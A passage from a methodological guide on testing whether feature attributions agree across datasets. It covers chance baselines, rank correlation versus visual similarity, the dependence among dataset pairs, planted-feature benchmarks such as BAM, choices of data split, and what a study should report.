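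The ratio of between-dataset overlap to repeat-run overlap, each measured above chance, also becomes unreliable when repeat runs overlap barely more than chance. If chance overlap is 0.125 and the datasets overlap by 0.18, the ratio is 0.73 when repeat runs overlap by 0.20 and 2.2 when they overlap by 0.15. The attributions are then too noisy for the comparison, and the researcher should reduce the noise first.

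An average baseline also doesn't show how often chance alone would produce a particular overlap. Two random top-ten lists from 80 features share at least three features about 11% of the time, so an overlap of 0.30 from a single pair of lists is weak evidence of any agreement.

### Rankings, distances and pictures

Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same attributions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) measured the disagreement between repeated SHAP runs and counted how often it exceeded a baseline. On a credit dataset, the distance between the sets of SHAP values almost never exceeded the baseline, but the change in the top three features exceeded it in 10% to 65% of comparisons. Small changes in value can reorder features whose scores are close. In one setting, the highest-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons, so the instability wasn't limited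 to features near the top-three cut-off.

The choice of $k$ matters for the same reason. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports the overlap for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on $k$. A researcher should choose one value for the main result in advance and report the results for other values beside it.

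Looking at attribution maps is a poor substitute for either measure. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) computed attribution maps for clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, using several networks. One network was trained on Fashion-MNIST and the others on handwritten digits, birds and dogs, or ImageNet. They compared the maps by rank correlation and by structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images.

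| Network compared with the Fashion-MNIST one | Gradient: similarity | Gradient: rank correlation | Guided Backpropagation: similarity | Guided Backpropagation: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Birds and dogs | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The plain gradient maps looked fairly similar, but their pixel rankings were uncorrelated. Someone comparing them by eye could easily conclude that the networks relied on the same parts of the clothes. Most of the 15 methods also produced similar-looking maps with uncorrelated rankings, though a few, including Guided Backpropagation, had moderate rank correlations. In a separate test, Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's higher layers. Its maps may therefore agree between networks because of the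 method and the image rather than what the networks learned.

The zero rank correlations also need a baseline from repeated training runs. Attributions from two networks trained on Fashion-MNIST with different seeds might have a low rank correlation too, since the order of hundreds of unimportant pixels is mostly noise. The result shows that attribution maps can look similar without ranking pixels similarly, but it doesn't show how much of the difference in rankings came from the training data.

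### Four datasets, twelve pairs

With four datasets, a researcher can train on each one and test on the other three, which gives 12 ordered pairs. Each dataset appears in six of these pairs, so the results are not independent. If one dataset is unusual, half of the results will be unusual for the same reason.

Suppose the overlap is 0.10 in the six pairs that include dataset D and 0.50 in the other six, so the average is 0.30. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.06 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.43, which is above the chance level of 0.125. But leaving out D raises the average to 0.50, and leaving out any other single dataset lowers it to 0.23. The jackknife, which estimates uncertainty from how much the average changes when each dataset is left out, gives a standard error of 0.20, which makes the interval far too wide to rule out chance.

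Four datasets give 12 ordered pairs. Using more seeds or explaining more inputs makes the result for each pair more precise, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about what would happen on a fifth dataset. Adding a fifth dataset would raise the number of ordered pairs to 20, but the number of independent units only from four to five. There are fewer independent units if two of the datasets share files or came from the same faulty software.

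Treating comparisons as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty in the average correlation. In the study of model types, Thackshanaramana made 93,510 comparisons, and the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.293. If all the comparisons were independent, the standard error of the average correlation would be about 0.001. But Thackshanaramana also estimated that the correlation has a variance of 0.074 between datasets. With 24 datasets, that variation alone gives a standard error of about 0.06, roughly 60 times as large.

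Question 1 is about ranking methods. Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test for comparing two classifiers and the Friedman test for comparing more. The same tests work for attribution methods if each dataset contributes one score per method. With four datasets, however, an exact two-sided Wilcoxon test cannot give a p-value below 0.125, even if one method wins on all four. Getting below 0.05 requires at least six datasets. A study with four should report all its results and avoid claims about datasets in general.

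### Tests with known answers

Attributions that agree across datasets can still be wrong. A researcher can test the attribution method by planting a feature that the classifier must use, then checking whether the method identifies it.

A classifier might ignore a planted feature that matches the label and use something else. Zhou and colleagues solved this by weakening the link between the original features and the label. With two classes, they kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, then planted a feature that matched the new labels. A classifier that ignores the planted feature has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$. If $r$ is 0.8 and a classifier scores 95% on a large test set, it must be using the planted feature.

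The share of attribution that the planted feature should receive depends on $r$. When $r$ is 0.5, the labels are random, so the planted feature should receive nearly all of it. For higher values, Zhou and colleagues calculated Shapley values for the classifier's accuracy and found that, if the classifier is nearly perfect, the share should be at least $1.5-r$, or 70% when $r$ is 0.8.

For the bird photographs in the first section, $r$ was 0.5. Zhou and colleagues also tested attention on text. They randomly labelled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A recurrent network with attention learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, though they made up 7.9% of the words.

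*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduced BAM, a benchmark of 100,000 images made by pasting one of ten kinds of object into one of ten kinds of scene. Yang and Kim trained one network to recognise the objects and another to recognise the scenes. Removing the objects reduced the first network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the same as guessing, but slightly improved the second's. A good attribution method should therefore assign the objects much more importance in the first network than in the second. This is question 3 with a known answer, since the images stay the same and only the classifier changes.

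Among the methods that score pixels, GradCAM showed the largest contrast between the two networks, while Guided Backpropagation gave similar maps for both. The plain gradient did poorly on this test but well on two others, which checked whether a method assigned too much importance to unimportant objects. So even when the right answers are known, the best method depends on which kind of mistake matters most.

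Zhou and colleagues object that some of BAM's answers aren't guaranteed to be correct, because when dogs appear only in bamboo forests, a network could ignore the dogs and recognise the forest. Yang and Kim checked this by removing the dogs, and accuracy on the bamboo forests fell from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in every kind of scene, removing them lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. The first network therefore used the dogs to some extent, but the check doesn't establish how much credit they should receive. The same objection applies to Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with dogs and birds in the first section.

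A planted feature makes an easy test, so failure is more informative than success. Yang and Kim say there is "no guarantee" that success carries over to real images. A planted feature is usually a single, clear signal, whereas natural shortcuts can be spread over many correlated features, such as the signs of an Android app's age. SHAP worked better on more visible watermarks in tests by Zhou and colleagues, but people are likely to miss the less visible artefacts. Randomising the labels also produces a different classifier from the one the researcher wants to explain.

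Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" on planted features before explaining the real model. A cross-dataset test could include two such controls. In the first, the researcher plants the same predictive feature in both datasets, and it should rank near the top of both classifiers' attributions. In the second, the planted feature predicts the label in one dataset but is random in the other, so its rank should differ sharply between the two classifiers. A single feature changes a top-ten overlap by only 0.1, so the researcher should check its rank directly or plant several features.

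### Pairwise transfer, LODO or dated splits

The way to divide the data depends on the kind of change that matters.

| Design | Best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise transfer | Finding which datasets differ and which features are responsible | Each classifier learns from only one source |
| LODO | Estimating performance on a new source when several are available for training | Classifiers share most of their training data |
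| Dated splits | Estimating how a detector and its attributions will change over time | Says little about data from another source |

Pairwise transfer suits question 3 best, because two classifiers can have entirely separate training data. It works only if each dataset contains both classes. Results should be reported separately for each pair. *Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that connection state had almost twice the SHAP importance when botnet detectors were tested on another dataset. That figure combines many detectors and dataset pairs, and the paper notes that a feature's importance may vary between them. Higher importance on unfamiliar data also doesn't show that the feature helped, as the MAX_TTL example demonstrated.

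LODO is closer to what a company would do if it had several datasets and expected data from a new source. It also allows datasets with only one class. But with four datasets, any two classifiers share two of their three training datasets, so their attributions will agree partly because of this overlap, as the coefficients of Fomin's probes did.

A detector that will face future attacks needs to be tested on data newer than its training data. If two sources cover the same years, the researcher can separate the effects of time and source by training on old data from source A and testing on three sets: new data from A, which changes only the date; old data from B, which changes only the source; and new data from B, which changes both.

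### What to disclose

Several of the studies above are hard to interpret because one detail is missing, such as the SHAP variant in the malware experiments or a table of correct and incorrect predictions for the network detectors. A published test should include at least:

- the question, and which of the classifier, explained inputs and reference data changed;
- each dataset's version, dates, labelling rule and class mix, and the number of duplicates removed;
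- the attribution method's variant, software and settings, and the source and size of the reference data;
- the raw overlap, the level expected by chance and the repeat-run agreement, with an account of what varied between the repeats;
- the classifier's recall and false-alarm rate on every dataset;
- the results for every pair of datasets, including those where the classifier predicted only one class.

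Releasing the feature rankings from each run would let other researchers try a different $k$ or measure of agreement without retraining anything.
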